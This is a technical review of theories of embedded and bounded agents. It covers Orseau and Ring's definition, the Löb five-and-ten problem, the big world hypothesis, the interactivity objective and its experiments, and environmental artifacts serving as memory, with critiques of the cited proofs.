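*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) redefines performance in two stages for agents that are part of their environment. In the first, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. The agent and environment no longer need separate symbols for actions and observations, because they can pass any message through the memory they share.

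In the next stage, the environment runs the code as well. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each possible next contents. With a utility function $u$ and weights $\gamma_t$ that sum to 1, the agent's value is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to a given length. The definition needs no limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The only choice in the formula is the designers' choice of $\pi_1$, and everything afterwards follows from the environment's laws.

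Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the *Game of Life*, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent is the initial pattern in one square region of the grid, and its utility is 1 as long as a smaller pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other patterns can travel across the grid and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them.

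They describe the best agent as the one whose heart survives the most steps on average, but this doesn't match the formula, which can give later steps less weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that always survives two steps is worth 0.75. A heart that has an equal chance of surviving ten steps or none lasts five steps on average but is worth only about 0.5.

An environment that can read an agent's code can discriminate against it. For any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run and with unlimited computing power.

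### Reasoning from the inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four ways in which embedded agents differ from agents like AIXI. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as their surroundings.

Embedded agents are too small to model the world exactly. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is therefore impossible for an embedded agent.

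Self-knowledge causes a different problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own source code and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of what each choice would earn. Suppose it found a proof that "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". It would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the agent did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.

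A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove that this is so. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that any statement with this property is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. An agent that sometimes acts at random can avoid this mistake if it plays similar games often enough, because it sees what it earns from taking each bill.

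### The big world hypothesis

Researchers who study continual learning mostly focus on the difference in size between the agent and its environment. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The Canadian institute Amii, in its 2023 summary of an earlier talk by Javed, adds that the agent can't represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data.

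Such an agent has to rely on an approximation, and it may do best to keep adjusting the approximation to its current surroundings. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes this as tracking the world instead of memorising it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that such a large world appears to the agent to be always changing.

An agent can be far smaller than its environment and still represent the optimal policy. A living room holds about $10^{27}$ molecules of air, which a two-state thermostat can't model. But if the next temperature reading depends only on the last one and on the heater, two states are enough to represent the optimal policy. The hypothesis has consequences for learning only when the parts of the world the agent can't represent affect its reward.

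A larger memory may not help a learner if the world grows too. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) compares a learner's memory with the number of possible states of the world. If the number of states grows at least in proportion to memory, the learner's loss eventually rises under the paper's assumptions. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the loss eventually falls.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also discusses the rival conjecture that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a learned simulator might transfer to the real world without further learning.

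### A world that contains its agents

Kumar and colleagues represented the big world by limiting the agent's information capacity. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits are ad hoc and hard to enforce, and may prevent designers from benefiting from larger agents. They instead derive a limit from the agent being part of its environment.

The agents are part of a *universal-local environment*, which consists of infinitely many cells. Each cell holds one of finitely many symbols, and all but finitely many cells are blank. "Universal" means the environment can run any computer program if its cells start with the right symbols. "Local" means every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood of that cell.

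The Game of Life meets both conditions. To predict a patch of 100 × 100 cells one step ahead, we need to know only the patch and the ring of 404 cells around it. For two steps, the ring must be two cells wide, which makes 816 cells.

An *embedded automaton* has input cells $X$, internal cells $\Theta$ and output cells $Y$. If these hold $x$, $\theta$ and $y$, the automaton's output and its next internal state are

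$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta).$$

This is close to the earlier definition of a bounded agent, except that the policy depends directly on the input as well as on the internal state.

Let $b^k(\Theta)$ be the surrounding cells that can affect the internal cells within $k$ steps. If $b^k(\Theta) = X$ for some $k$, everything that influences the automaton's memory arrives through its inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is then equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a POMDP. The hidden state is the whole grid, the observations are the contents of $X$, and the actions are the contents of $Y$.

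For the patch of 100 × 100 cells, the ring of 404 cells can serve as the input with $k = 1$. The condition doesn't ensure that the inputs and memory determine the output, so defining $\pi$ requires assuming this separately. In the Game of Life, cells along the patch's own edge could serve as outputs.

The patch has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible configurations, so an agent in it can have at most that many states. The grid has infinitely many configurations, so the environment has more capacity than any agent inside it. Lewandowski and colleagues write the agent's limit as $|\Theta|$, which is correct only if $|\Theta|$ counts configurations instead of cells.

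### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose an objective for such agents. It uses *algorithmic complexity*, $\mathbb{K}(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A very short program can output a thousand zeros, but the shortest program for a typical sequence of a thousand coin tosses is about as long as the sequence itself. $\mathbb{K}(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$.

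An agent's *behaviour* at time $t$ is the pair $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$ of its input and output. Let $p$ be the agent's past behaviour and $f$ its behaviour over the next $T$ steps. The agent's *interactivity* is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given its past:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(f) - \mathbb{K}(f \mid p).$$

Interactivity is high when the future is complex in itself but easy to predict from the past. Endless zeros and endless coin tosses both score close to 0, the zeros because their future is simple and the coin tosses because the past doesn't help predict them.

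Theorem 1 in the paper is that an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between two limits that both grow with its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C - O(1) < \max \mathbb{I}_T \le C + O(1), \qquad \alpha < 1,$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generates its own behaviour. But behaviour includes inputs, which can come from outside. Suppose the environment shows a thermostat a random sequence of a million bits over and over. Once the thermostat has received the whole sequence, its next million inputs are complex in themselves but trivial to predict from the past. Even a thermostat jammed on "on" then has an interactivity of about a million bits, whatever its capacity.

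The upper limit holds if the agent controls everything it observes. In that case, a simple device nearly reaches it by storing 1,000 random bits, playing them in a loop, and using about ten more bits to track its position. Its interactivity over 1,000 steps is close to 1,000 bits, but it learns nothing in the ordinary sense.

### Measuring interactivity by prediction error

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with squared prediction errors. The agent trains a value function $v$, with parameters $\theta$, to predict the discounted sum of its future behaviour. Its error at step $i$ is

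$$\delta_i(\theta) = b_i + \gamma v(b_i;\theta) - v(b_{i-1};\theta),$$

and the computable version of interactivity at time $t$ is

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T = \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+T-1}\big[\delta_i^2(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta_i^2(\theta_{i-1})\big].$$

In each pair of errors, one comes from a copy of the value function frozen at the present, and the other from a copy that keeps learning. The score measures how much learning reduces the error.

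For example, let $\gamma = 0$ and let the value function be a single weight $w$ that predicts the next action as $w$ times the current one. The agent has been repeating the same action, so $w = 1$. If its actions now alternate between 1 and −1, the frozen copy has a squared error of 4 at every step. With a step size of 0.5, the learning copy's squared errors are 4, 1 and 0.25. Over three steps, the score is 12 − 5.25 = 6.75. Once the value function has learned to predict the alternation, alternating scores zero, so the agent has to do something else to score higher.

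An agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning (Theorem 2). *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) had proposed these two properties as requirements for a simulated big world. That paper's objective is to minimise average error under a capacity limit, which doesn't reward learning for its own sake.

### Linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the objective on agents that observe only their own last action, a vector of 1,000 numbers. At each step, the agent:

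1. plans ten actions ahead;
2. scores the plan with a frozen and a learning copy of its value function;
3. adjusts its policy to increase the difference between their errors;
4. takes an action and updates the value function.

Some of the policies were deep networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The others were deep *linear* networks, which have several layers but no such units. The value function was linear in every case.

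The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained theirs by producing waves that kept changing, so that a fixed linear function could predict them only for a short time. Making the linear networks wider increased interactivity slightly, and making them deeper increased it a lot, though it also fluctuated more.

Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to *loss of plasticity*, the tendency of deep networks to become worse at learning over a long run. (Plasticity here has its ordinary machine learning meaning, not the earlier one of an information measure.) But they acknowledge that their training method may be partly responsible. The networks had at most four layers, but planning ten steps ahead made them behave like forty-layer networks during training, which can make training unstable.

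The linear value function may also have favoured the linear policies. A linear policy's next action is a linear function of its last one, apart from rescaling, so a linear value function is well suited to predicting the next action. Testing nonlinear value functions would help separate these explanations.

### Whether such an agent must keep learning

For the value function, the claim that an agent must never stop learning follows from how the score is defined. If the value function stops changing, the frozen and learning copies are identical, so the score is zero.

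The argument about the policy is weaker, because the value function doesn't have to converge when the policy is fixed. Lewandowski and colleagues reason that a fixed policy produces predictable actions, so the value function could converge and interactivity would fall. But a fixed policy could use a counter to repeat one action for ten steps, alternate for ten steps, and so on forever. The single weight from the earlier example would then never settle, and the agent would score again after every change of pattern.

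More generally, whether an agent's policy has stopped changing depends on whether we count the weights as part of the rule or the memory. For automata, Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining "stopped learning" as never changing internal state again. By that definition, both the device that plays its 1,000 bits in a loop and a thermostat are still learning.

None of this shows that an agent seeking *reward* must keep learning. The working thermostat earns 0.7 per step in its usual room, and no controller can earn more, even though the thermostat is a tiny part of the world that computes it. If we gave it a value function and then froze it, its interactivity score would fall to zero and its reward would stay the same. A heater that kept switching in new patterns could score well on interactivity, but it would earn less than 0.7. Continual learning needs a separate justification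 when the goal is reward, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of a small network that has to relearn electricity prices each season.

Lewandowski and colleagues defend the objective mainly as a test of continual learning. Experiments usually rely on changes that researchers design by hand, such as scrambled labels. An agent that seeks interactivity creates its own changes, so the test needs no data or external environment and becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable. They also suggest using interactivity as an additional reward to encourage exploration. This reward isn't for building an accurate model of the world, as curiosity rewards are, or for gaining control, as empowerment is.

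They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward. The looping device is a counterexample under the exact definition, because it sustains high interactivity but can't learn any other behaviour. The speculation is more plausible for the version based on prediction error, which at least requires a value function that learns.

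### Marks that replace memory

Being part of a larger world can also help a bounded agent, because the agent can store information outside itself. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page can infer that she has already seen that page unfolded.

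Their main theorem is that if a history contains an artifact, we can drop one observation from the history without losing any information about the next observation. The proof drops the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. This step requires the artifact to reveal exactly when that observation occurred, but the definition of an artifact only requires the observation to have occurred at some time.

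The proof also covers only histories in which the artifact appears, whereas the theorem uses mutual information, which averages over all histories. Suppose a lamp either flashes or stays dark, with equal probability. After a flash, either a bell or a buzzer sounds, also with equal probability. After darkness, the buzzer always sounds. The bell is an artifact of the flash. If a third signal reports both earlier signals, the full history provides 1.5 bits about it. The history provides only 0.81 bits if the lamp signal is dropped, and 1 bit if the sound is dropped instead.

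An agent in this environment still has to remember the lamp, in case the buzzer sounds. A mark can replace memory only if it is present whenever the agent needs the information.

Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which a Q-learning agent had to find a hidden goal in a 13 × 13 grid. They compared an empty grid with one that showed the shortest path and one where the agent left a gradually fading trail. The table gives the average total reward over thirty runs for linear agents with different numbers of learned weights per action.

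| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path shown | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned about as much reward as agents with 400 weights that couldn't. But the researchers drew the path, so it works like a signpost rather than a record of what the agent did. The agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of memory and perception.

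The trail is a better test of memory. An agent with 256 weights and a trail earned more reward than one with 400 weights and no trail, and the difference was statistically significant. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence that an agent with 400 weights and a trail did better than a larger one without a trail, but in their table it earned slightly less than the only larger agent without one. Random paths and landmarks also helped some agents, so part of the trail's benefit may come from making places easier to tell apart.

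Marks in the environment can reduce an agent's minimal size, as Abel and colleagues define it, without changing what the agent does. An agent that presses a button for ten steps and then stops needs eleven states to count the steps. If the environment counts the presses and turns on a light after the tenth, the same agent needs only two states, one for pressing and one for stopping. Under Martin and colleagues' definition, one state is enough because the policy also reads the current observation directly.

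A bounded agent with enough room to make marks in its environment can do things that no finite internal memory would allow. Suppose an agent must heat a room exactly when it has recorded at least as many cold readings as warm ones. No bounded agent can do this if it has to keep the tally in its own memory. But an agent with only a few states could do it by moving a peg up an endless scale after each cold reading and down after each warm one, if it can see when the peg is near zero.

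Similarly, the control unit of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has finitely many states but can carry out any computation because it writes on an unlimited tape. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an embedded automaton can do only what a finite-state machine can, but this is true only if the automaton can't use its surroundings as a tape. The agent is bounded if we count only the control unit as the agent, but not if we include the tape.
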